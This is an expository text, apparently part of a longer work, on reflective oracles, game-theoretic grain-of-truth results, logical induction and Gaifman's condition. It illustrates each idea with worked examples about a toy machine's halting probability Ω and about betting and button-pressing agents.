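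An arbitration oracle is defined by a single universal requirement: for every program and every step, if the program returns a bit at that step, the oracle gives that bit. A halting oracle must also meet the requirement that whenever it answers "halts", there is a step at which the program halts. Taylor's logic would have to express the first requirement but prevent anyone from combining "for every" and "there is" to express the second. Taylor left open whether such a logic is possible, but thought it could clarify the foundations of mathematics, computer science and the empirical sciences.

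## Reflective oracles: consistent answers in place of halting facts

An agent that deals with other agents has to predict machines as powerful as itself, some of which are trying to predict it. The agents considered so far can't generally do this. AIXI, for example, is uncomputable, so its hypotheses about the world don't normally include a world that contains a second AIXI. An agent with a stronger oracle would have the same problem, because it couldn't generally predict other agents with that oracle. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle, but its answers don't always show whether a machine halts.

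### Two players who know each other's programs

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each could work out what the other will choose, the first would always match and the second would always differ, which is impossible. If they run each other's programs to find out, each simulation contains another simulation and neither player ever finishes.

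A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and the players are now machines that consult the oracle. By Turing's argument, no oracle can decide halting for machines that consult that same oracle.

Game theory avoids the problem by letting players choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better on average by changing only their own strategy. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. But game theory treats players as a special kind of object, separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat an opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, like a rock or a cloud.

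### What a reflective oracle must answer

The definition concerns machines that can flip coins and consult the oracle O. Such a machine T may output 1, output 0 or run forever. A question to O consists of T, its input if it has one, and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether T outputs 1 with probability above p. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

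1. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
2. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers 0.

These are T's probabilities when it runs with O itself. If neither condition applies, O may give either answer or choose between them at random.

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. O must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5. From 0.3 to 0.5, it may give either answer or choose at random. If T is certain to output 0 or 1, O has this choice only when the threshold exactly equals the probability that T outputs 1. Random answers are independent, even when a machine repeats a query.

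For an ordinary yes/no program and a threshold of 1/2, the conditions require O to give the program's output whenever the program halts. A reflective oracle can therefore serve as an arbitration oracle.

### The machine that does the opposite

Let T query O about T itself, with a threshold of 1/2, and output the opposite of O's answer. If O returns 1 with probability a, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

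- If a is less than 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The first condition then makes O answer 1 every time, so a is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If a is greater than 1/2, T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2. The second condition then makes a equal to 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If a is exactly 1/2, neither condition applies and O is free to answer at random, as assumed.

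Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin flip. If T uses a threshold of 0.9 instead, then by the same reasoning O must answer 1 with probability 0.1.

The contradiction would return if T could calculate a, or even estimate it to within 1/3, instead of receiving random answers. T could output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so its output would be certain. O would then have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and T could tell which and output the opposite. So no program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities.

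### Why a consistent set of answers exists

A reflective oracle must answer questions about all machines at once, and each answer can change what many other machines do. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists. They use two infinite tables, which must satisfy four rules. One table gives the probability that O answers 1 to each question. The other gives each machine a value between 0 and 1, which represents its probability of outputting 1. Each stage of a machine's calculation counts as a separate machine.

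1. If a machine halts with output 0 or 1, its value is that output.
2. If a machine takes an ordinary step, its value equals the value of the next stage.
3. If a machine flips a coin or consults O, its value is the average of the values of the two possible next stages, weighted by their probabilities.
4. O answers 1 if a machine's value is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, O may answer 1 with any probability.

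The rules require the value of the machine that does the opposite to be 1 − a. As the value rises past 1/2, the probability given by rule 4 jumps from 0 to 1. If O couldn't randomise, the graph of rule 4 would have a gap there, and the line for 1 − a would pass through it. Randomising fills the gap with every probability between 0 and 1, so the line and the graph meet at a = 1/2. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to all machines and questions together.

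A machine's value in these tables is at least its probability of outputting 1 and at most 1 minus its probability of outputting 0, so the oracle is reflective. For a program that takes ordinary steps forever, rule 2 requires only that the value stay the same from each stage to the next. The value can therefore be any number from 0 to 1, so the oracle can give any answer about such a program.

### What the oracle makes of Ω

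The papers don't state the following result, but it follows from the definition. Let T choose a program for a universal machine by coin flips, run it, and output 1 if it halts. T outputs 1 with probability Ω and never outputs 0. The first condition makes O answer 1 at every threshold below Ω. The second never applies, because it requires 0 > 1 − p and p is at most 1. The definition therefore doesn't constrain O's answers at thresholds from Ω to 1, so O could answer 1 to every question about T.

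An agent can turn O's answers into a number by repeatedly halving an interval. It asks at threshold 1/2, then at 3/4 if the answer is 1 or at 1/4 if it is 0, and so on. The oracle in the existence proof has a single cutoff for each machine, which is the machine's value in the table. It answers 1 at thresholds below the cutoff and 0 at thresholds above it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) includes this single cutoff in its definition. For T, the cutoff lies in the range from Ω to 1, and repeated halving converges to it.

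Leike and colleagues don't require a single cutoff, so O might answer 0 at one free threshold and 1 at a higher one. Halving may then give a different number each time, but never one below Ω. They use the average, which also lies between Ω and 1.

Every value in this range is possible. Since T never consults O, we can fix the answers about T in advance, using any cutoff from Ω to 1. The existence theorem then guarantees consistent answers about all other machines. Wyeth and colleagues use the same argument for a machine that never halts.

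The toy machine with four programs shows how the range depends on the way we write T. Suppose again that program 111 searches for a contradiction in PA, so the halting probability is 0.625.

| What T does with the random program | O must answer 1 below | O must answer 0 above |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 if it halts, and otherwise keeps waiting | 0.625 | no threshold |
| The same, but outputs 0 at once for program 10, which provably never halts | 0.625 | 0.75 |
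| Outputs 1 if it halts within 50 steps, and 0 if not | 0.625 | 0.625 |

In the first version, O may use a cutoff of 0.9, although no model of PA makes the toy machine's halting probability greater than 0.75. The second version narrows the range of possible cutoffs by building a proof into T. For a universal machine, T could search for such proofs while the program runs, but the range would never shrink to a single number, because Ω would then be computable. The third version fixes O's answers everywhere except at 0.625. For a universal machine, though, the cutoff would be the probability of halting within 50 steps, which is less than Ω.

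An agent that relies on these values can make a choice it could prove wrong. Of the two earlier bets, which pay out with probabilities Ω and ½(1 + Ω), the second is provably better. On the toy machine these probabilities are 0.625 and 0.8125. A reflective oracle may use cutoffs of 0.95 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so an agent that compares the cutoffs chooses the first. The oracle may also give different cutoffs to two programs that simulate the same lottery, because it assigns cutoffs to the text of a program rather than to the probability the program represents.

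A designer can avoid this by having the environment report every day whether the program has halted or is still running. The environment then always produces an observation and leaves no missing probability for the oracle to assign. If the agent also discounts later payments, it can calculate the value of each bet to any accuracy, as it can in any known environment that always continues. The agent is then judging how soon the program is likely to halt rather than whether it ever will.

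### From choosing an action to Nash equilibrium

Reflective oracles are most useful for breaking ties. Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The agent queries the oracle O about E with a threshold of 1/2 and takes the action O returns.

For example, let action 0 pay $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 pay $15, with a utility of 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, which is below 1/2, so O must answer 0. If the utilities were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and O could give either answer. The agent always gets a best action without having to determine whether there is a tie, the step that made exact optimality so hard for AIXI.

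The method also works if the utilities depend on other agents that consult O. In Matching Pennies, let the first player choose heads with probability g and the second with probability h. The first player's machine E favours heads with probability h, and the second player's favours heads with probability 1 − g. If h were greater than 1/2, O would make the first player always choose heads, so g would be 1. O would then make the second player always choose tails, so h would be 0, which contradicts the assumption that h is greater than 1/2. An h below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so h must be 1/2. The same reasoning gives g = 1/2.

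Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices in a game form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle O meets the reflective conditions for the questions they ask. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. The randomness in the agents' strategies comes from the oracle's random answers, so no agent needs special treatment.

Conversely, the equilibria of a game can provide consistent oracle answers. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of n questions about machines that consult O at most B times each, and only on questions in the set. They construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose equilibria give consistent answers to all n questions. For the machine that does the opposite of what O predicts, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The first player's strategy represents the oracle's answer. The second gives an independent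 random answer, as a real call to the oracle would. The third plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the second, which forces the second player's probabilities to match the first's.

### A limit computable reflective oracle

The fixed-point theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists without showing how to find one. Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that approaches one.

1. List all the questions. At stage k, consider possible tables of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).
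2. Check a table by running the machines in those questions for k steps. If a machine hasn't finished, or needs an answer that isn't in the table, treat it as having no output yet. Reject the table if it already violates one of the conditions.
3. If a table passes, look for a finer table at stage k + 1 that extends it and also passes. If there isn't one, go back and try another.

Each stage of the search has only finitely many tables. A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded answers pass every check, so the search can always continue. Each part of the table changes only finitely many times, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. This oracle is therefore limit computable.

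Therefore, no single method can solve the halting problem using an arbitrary reflective oracle. If one could, it would also work with the limit computable oracle. A machine with answers to all halting questions could then calculate that oracle's probabilities to within 1/3, including the probability for a question about itself. It could then do the opposite with certainty, which is the contradiction described earlier.

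The same is true of Ω. Suppose some machine output 1 with probability Ω and 0 with probability 1 − Ω, whichever reflective oracle it used. The oracle would then have to use Ω as its cutoff, and repeatedly halving the interval containing the cutoff would reveal Ω's digits. Since those digits decide halting, no such machine can exist.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round and acts optimally given its updated beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies (a "grain of truth"), play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

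Priors that meet this condition are hard to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate. Suppose the players consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any prior over these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so the condition holds. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies considered. The class of all computable strategies has a similar problem, because an optimal learner must usually be more powerful than the strategies it learns about.

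Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy, and they show that it contains the best responses too:

1. The oracle assigns the missing probability of every machine by halving, so each machine's probabilities add up to 1.
2. A machine with the oracle can approximate a weighted mixture of all these machines from below, and the oracle completes that mixture too. The completed mixture is therefore in the class.
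3. An agent can find its best action under the mixture by asking the oracle to compare two actions at a time. Its optimal strategy is therefore also in the class.

The result seems to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved that, for certain repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once. The players must learn to predict each other. The class must contain simple modifications of its strategies, such as swapping the names of two actions. It must always contain a nearly best response. For every randomised strategy in the class, there must also be a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised strategy plays with at least some fixed probability.

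The reflective class fails the last condition. At round t, a strategy can query the oracle about the tth machine on a list of all machines and do the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so in some round it takes an action that the querying strategy never takes in that round.

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young gave another argument, which changes each payoff by a small random real number. The probability that two actions have exactly equal values is then zero, so rational players never randomise. In Matching Pennies, players who don't randomise either fail to predict each other or miss chances to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so doesn't allow arbitrary real changes to the payoffs. They add that the players' mixtures have missing probability, the same shortfall that complicates M, and that the oracle can assign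 it so that two actions have exactly equal values.

### Known and unknown games

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that the players know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could do better by changing strategy, but each player's prior assigns a high probability to never getting a reward again if it deviates. They therefore never experiment and never discover that this belief is wrong.

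Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent picks one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this in any computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. With the limit computable oracle, these strategies are also limit computable. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

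Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. They prove that Bayesian players in a known, computable repeated game converge to play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players must see each other's moves, know their own payoffs and share the same reflective oracle, but they don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

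Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles from yes/no outputs to any finite set of outputs, and show that these more general oracles can still be limit computable. Another application is Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The theory applies to such an agent only if its strategy belongs to the class it uses to model itself, and reflective oracles provide such a class.

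Wyeth and colleagues' result for Thompson sampling requires prior weights that add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute to any accuracy. Solomonoff's weights usually add up to less than 1, so an agent using them would sometimes fail to pick an environment. Wyeth and colleagues don't know how to use the oracle to make these weights add up to 1.

### Choosing an oracle and sharing it

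Many oracles satisfy the definition, and the choice between them affects what agents do. Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each must choose left or right. There are three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or each chooses at random with equal probability. Different reflective oracles produce different equilibria. If one driver consults an oracle that sends both to the left and the other consults one that sends both to the right, they will collide, even though each oracle is consistent on its own.

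The theorems therefore assume that all the agents share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real players. They think it is more reasonable for a single agent that models itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. In principle, agents could also agree to run the same search procedure, which would lead them all towards the same oracle. But they would have to coordinate before the game starts, and the theory doesn't explain how.

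As with an arbitration oracle, an agent can't learn about halting from the free answers unless it knows something about how the oracle chooses them. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it computable, so not all reflective oracles are limit computable. If an ordinary program can calculate a distribution to any accuracy, machines can reproduce it with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether this is true of any other distributions.

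### A version with a time limit

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an exploratory online post, proposes a computable version. Requiring correct answers only about machines that finish within, say, a polynomial number of steps isn't enough, because a machine can get around this limit. Given a number n, it simulates some long-running program for n steps. If the program hasn't halted, the machine queries the oracle about its own output on a number exponentially larger than n. Writing down such a number takes only about n digits, so each machine in the resulting chain of queries stays within its own limit. The chain as a whole can still simulate any program that halts, however long it takes.

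The post therefore sets one limit at the start of the chain. Every machine the oracle answers questions about, every machine those machines ask about, and so on, must keep its running time and the length of its questions within this limit. If any machine exceeds the limit, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many questions fit within the limit, so the problem becomes finding an equilibrium among finitely many machines.

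Such an oracle would still be powerful. A machine could run a few steps of a long calculation and then ask the oracle about another machine that continues from there. As long as the intermediate working stays short, the first machine could obtain the result of a calculation much longer than its own time limit. The oracle could also determine whether a puzzle has a solution. Suppose a machine guesses a solution at random and outputs 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Querying the oracle about this machine, with a positive threshold smaller than the chance of any single guess, would reveal whether a solution exists.

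These results are preliminary, and the post describes them as about two hours' work. A commenter said the proof that such oracles exist didn't seem rigorous, though they expected it to hold up. They also said an upper bound on the oracles' power was still missing.

If the construction works, an agent could use it to ask for the probability that a random program halts within a given number of steps, provided the simulation fits within the limit. A machine that outputs 0 when time runs out always produces an output, so the oracle's cutoff must equal this probability exactly. This would give the agent an accurate lower bound on Ω, but no information about programs that take longer to halt.

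## Logical induction: computable beliefs about uncomputable numbers

The universal prior M, AIXI and reflective oracles are all uncomputable, so an agent we could build needs another way to form beliefs about Ω. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to all mathematical sentences and revises them at each time step, without waiting for proofs.

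Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement that implies it. An agent that obeys these laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

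### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as a share that pays one coin if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must buy or sell that share. A theorem prover outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

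A trader is a strategy for choosing each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, based on all the prices so far. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n³. Because we may not yet know which shares will pay out, we value the trader's holdings each day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that propositional logic can't rule out, given the theorems published by that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

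The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A computable market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears on the list, every share is worth one coin. The trader then gains half a coin a day forever, after risking only a fixed amount.

The criterion also restricts the prices of sentences that the theory never settles. On the toy machine from earlier, where program 111 searches for a contradiction in PA, PA can't settle the second binary digit of the halting probability, but it proves that the digit is 0 or 1. If the market prices "the second digit is 0" at 0.2 and "the second digit is 1" at 0.3, a trader can buy one share of each for half a coin, and together the shares are worth one coin whichever sentence is true. A trader who can repeat this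 every day exploits the market.

Some sentences refer to the market itself, such as a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5. A trader who bought χ at every price below 0.5 and sold it at every other price would always profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Random answers play a similar role for a reflective oracle. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader and relies on this continuity to set prices at which the large trader has no reason to trade.

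In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. They designed logical inductors to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from those two. They don't offer the algorithm as a practical tool, since it uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to reach sensible prices.

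### Ω as a logically uncertain variable

A logically uncertain variable is a formula that a theory proves is true of exactly one number. One of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise", where the conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The variable has only one value, but an agent can reasonably be unsure which.

Ω qualifies because ZFC proves that the running totals of the weights of halted programs have exactly one least upper bound. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the agent's expectation on day n is

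E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + P_n(X > 2/n) + … + P_n(X > (n − 1)/n)],

where P_n is the price on day n. Suppose that n is 8 and the agent is certain that X is 5/8. It prices the five sentences from "X > 0" to "X > 4/8" at 1 and the other three at 0, so the expectation is 5/8. A more obvious method would divide the range into intervals and multiply each one's position by the price of "X lies in this interval". But an agent that hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value might put high prices on several intervals at once, and the total could exceed 1. The formula above always gives a result between 0 and 1.

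The sentence "Ω > i/n" means that the running total exceeds i/n at some stage. PA can express this, so an agent that reasons in PA can use the same formula. It only has to look up n of its own prices and average them. A computable agent can therefore have a numerical expectation of Ω every day, although it can't compute Ω.

### A few days of prices

The table tracks an agent's expectation of the toy machine's halting probability, again called Ω. The prices are invented, and we assume the agent responds to each discovery immediately. To keep the arithmetic short, we divide the range into eighths every day instead of using a precision that grows with n.

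| Day | New discovery | Sum of the prices of Ω > 0, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8 | Ω > 4/8 | Ω > 5/8 | Ω > 6/8 | Ω > 7/8 | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 halts | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 never halts | 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 110 halts | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.635 |

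When program 0 halts, the agent learns that Ω is at least 0.5, and its expectation rises. The proof that program 10 never halts rules out every value above 0.75 and lowers the agent's expectation. The true value is 0.625, so the expectation is too high on day 2 and too low on day 10. Unlike the running total, the expectation isn't a bound on Ω.

After day 50, the only open question is whether 111 halts, since Ω exceeds 5/8 exactly if it does. The expectation is 5/8 plus one eighth of the probability the agent assigns to "111 halts". The agent may keep adjusting that probability, but no proof in PA will justify moving it to 0 or 1.

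On a universal machine, infinitely many programs are like 111, and by Chaitin's theorem PA can prove the values of only finitely many digits. The agent keeps finding better lower bounds by running programs, and it can discount the programs that provably never halt, but it never learns the remaining digits.

### Where the prices settle

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, whether or not the theory proves or disproves the sentence. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.5, a trader could buy a share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high. Each round would earn the trader at least a tenth of a coin, so the total profit would grow without bound.

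The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call coherence in the limit. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and every sentence that the theory refutes has a limiting price of 0. If the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over worlds, where a world assigns true or false to every sentence without contradicting the theory. One of these worlds describes the ordinary numbers. Others come from nonstandard models, and 111 halts in some of those.

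Finally, logical inductors are non-dogmatic. A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the theory can't refute it, and below 1 if the theory can't prove it. The proof of the first part uses a trader who starts with one coin. The trader spends half of it on a share when the price drops below 1/2, a quarter on another when the price drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for one coin. Because the theory can't refute the sentence, there would always be a possible assignment in which every share pays out, so the trader would exploit the market.

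If PA can't settle the millionth digit of Ω, the price of "the millionth digit is 1" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, and the price of "the millionth digit is 0" converges to 1 minus that number. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that if a theory can't refute a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is at least C × 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant.

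These results don't determine the price. Logical inductors learn to price "the nth digit of π is a 7" at about 0.1 for large n, provided those digits are hard to predict. The algorithmic randomness of Ω's digits similarly suggests a price of 0.5 for a distant digit. But the general theorem about such patterns applies only to sentences that the theory proves or disproves, and the theory can determine only finitely many digits of Ω.

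### Why the limiting expectation exceeds Ω

The agent's expectations converge as well. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limit, written E∞(X), is the average of X's values in all the worlds, weighted by the limiting probabilities. If the theory is consistent, includes PA and has axioms that a program can list, we can derive from this that E∞(Ω) is always greater than Ω.

1. Some program p runs forever, although the theory can't prove it. By non-dogmatism, "p halts" has a limiting price h above 0.
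2. As with the nonstandard models described earlier, no world makes Ω smaller than its true value, and a world where p halts makes it larger by at least 2^(−|p|).
3. The average over all worlds is then at least Ω + h × 2^(−|p|), which is greater than Ω.

On the toy machine, 111 is the only such program, so the limit is exactly 0.625 + h/8. If the price of "111 halts" settles at 0.08, as the table suggests, the agent's expectation settles at 0.635.

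Adding axioms can reduce the error. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. An agent that conditions on the consistency of PA will eventually assign "111 halts" a probability close to 0, and its expectation for the toy machine will converge to 0.625. On a universal machine, however, the same derivation applies to the enlarged theory, with another program in place of 111.

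A reflective oracle can also overestimate Ω and may rank the two earlier bets, which pay out with probabilities Ω and ½(1 + Ω), in the wrong order. If a logical inductor's theory proves that one variable is a fixed combination of others, such as Z = ½(1 + X), the inductor's expectations come ever closer to satisfying the same equation. It will therefore correctly prefer the second bet from some day onwards, as long as the theory can prove some upper bound on Ω below 1.

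A much simpler program has a more accurate limit. It counts every program as running forever until that program halts, so its estimate of Ω is the running total, which converges to the true value. But it gives a long calculation no chance of finishing until the calculation has finished. A logical inductor can do better when an efficient method generates an endless series of programs that all halt. Its price on day n for "the nth program halts" converges to 1, even if the programs take far longer than n days to run. If the theory proves that all the programs in an efficiently generated series run forever, the price converges to 0.

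A logical inductor may therefore have the better estimate of Ω for a very long time, even though the running total is better in the limit. The theorems put no bound on when this advantage appears. They also hold despite bad prices on any finite number of days. For example, the market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to 0 on day 23.

### Contracts with and without a deadline

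The extra probability can affect decisions. In the contract described earlier, the agent receives one coin now and must pay 100 coins if 111 ever halts. Its expected payment is 100 times the price of "111 halts", so it should accept if that price is below 0.01. In fact 111 never halts, but non-dogmatism guarantees only that the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. At the table's price of 0.08, the agent would refuse.

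The agent does better if the contract has a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "111 halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0. If each day's offer covers only the first f(n) steps, then from some day on the agent will accept every offer. It becomes nearly certain that 111 won't halt within f(n) steps, yet it still gives some probability to the claim that 111 halts at some step. These beliefs are compatible because 111 could halt at a nonstandard step.

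Keeping such possibilities open lets a logical inductor explicitly consider the possibility that the aliens' black box is a halting oracle, which M can't do. Suppose we add a new symbol to the theory for each of the box's answers. The hypothesis that every answer correctly states whether the corresponding program halts is then a set of sentences that a program can list and that is consistent with PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices give positive probability to every hypothesis of this kind. However, a logical inductor still can't tell a genuine halting oracle from a nonstandard imitation.

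### The Gaifman condition

A designer could try to exclude nonstandard numbers from the agent's beliefs. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman introduced a condition on probabilities that does this for arithmetic. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extend it to higher-order logic, in which sentences can also refer to functions of functions. For arithmetic, the condition is

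P(for every n, φ(n)) = the limit, as N grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(N)).

Gaifman's condition makes "for every n" refer only to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, let φ(n) be "111 has not halted by step n". PA proves φ(n) for each ordinary n, so every finite conjunction of these sentences has probability 1. The condition then requires "111 never halts" to have probability 1 too. The limiting prices of a logical inductor break the condition, because they are 1 for each conjunction but less than 1 for "111 never halts".

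In pure arithmetic, Gaifman's condition removes all uncertainty. If an assignment obeys the laws of probability, gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and meets the condition, then it gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

1. If a sentence has no quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"), PA settles it by a finite calculation, so its probability is correct.
2. Suppose the probabilities of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all correct. If "for every n, φ(n)" is true, each finite conjunction has probability 1, and so does the whole sentence. If it is false, some φ(k) has probability 0, and so does every conjunction that includes φ(k). The limit is therefore 0.
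3. "There is an n such that φ(n)" is the negation of "for every n, not φ(n)", so its probability is correct too. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one built by adding quantifiers one at a time to the front of a formula without any, so the argument reaches them all.

An agent with these probabilities would have an expectation of exactly Ω, but no computable process can converge to them. If a program's prices did, the probabilities would be limit computable, and a machine with a halting oracle could answer every question in arithmetic, which is impossible, as explained earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues set aside Hutter and colleagues' approach for a similar reason, citing a 2013 result by Sawin and Demski that it has no computable approximation.

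Hutter and colleagues instead want an agent to be able to confirm general laws from observations, for instance that all ravens are black. Arithmetic doesn't settle such sentences, so Gaifman's condition leaves room for uncertainty about them. If an assignment meets the condition and doesn't rule out too much in advance, the agent can learn a true general law in the limit. Some critics see no need for conditions on infinite limits, because experience is always finite. Hutter and colleagues answer that it is usually much easier to prove a result about the limit first and then improve on it.

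Hutter and colleagues also consider a principle that they trace to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Its strong form assigns positive probability to every sentence that is true in at least one model. This conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, "111 halts" is true in a nonstandard model, so the strong principle requires a positive probability, while Gaifman's condition requires 0. Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition and adopt a weaker version of the principle. No evidence can ever raise a probability of 0, which is the usual argument against assigning it. This does an agent no harm when the claim is a false one about whether a program halts, but no computable method identifies all such claims with certainty.

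### A button that may never be pressed

An agent's goals can also depend on uncomputable facts. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a common picture of rational preferences. In this picture, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, and the agent's utility function gives each world a number that a program can calculate to any accuracy from the description.

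In his counterexample, an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button, regardless of when it presses it, and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an infinite string of bits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button. A program that calculates the utility must give its answer after reading finitely many bits. If those bits are all 0s, the agent might still press the button later or might never press it, and the utilities in these two cases differ by 20. This simple utility function is therefore uncomputable.

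Demski instead assigns values directly to events, such as "the agent presses the button at some point", without first giving a utility to every complete world. He takes this approach from axioms by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The main requirement is that an event's value must equal the average of its parts' values, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to pressing it on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/9, and its expected utility is about −7.8. After ten days, its expected utility is about −9.98. The agent can calculate all these values without finding out whether it will ever press the button. Pressing the button is worth 10,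 so this agent would press it immediately.

A reviewer of Demski's post asked how often the expectations are computable when the utility function isn't. In the reviewer's example, coin flips choose a program for a universal machine, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability of any finite record of presses is computable, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Ω. The expected utility is therefore 20Ω − 10, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

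Demski's simple method fails in this example, but an agent can still have a coherent expectation. Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which utility is a logically uncertain variable. In the reviewer's example, a logical inductor can estimate the utility on day n as 20 × E_n(Ω) − 10. The inductor can compute this number, and no efficient trader can exploit its prices, but the estimate converges to a value that is too high. Suppose the coin flips choose one of the toy machine's four programs, and 50 days pass without a press. The program must then be 10 or 111. Since 111 has a third of the remaining weight, an agent with a limiting price of 0.08 for "111 halts" gives a future press a probability of about 0.027, when the true probability is 0.

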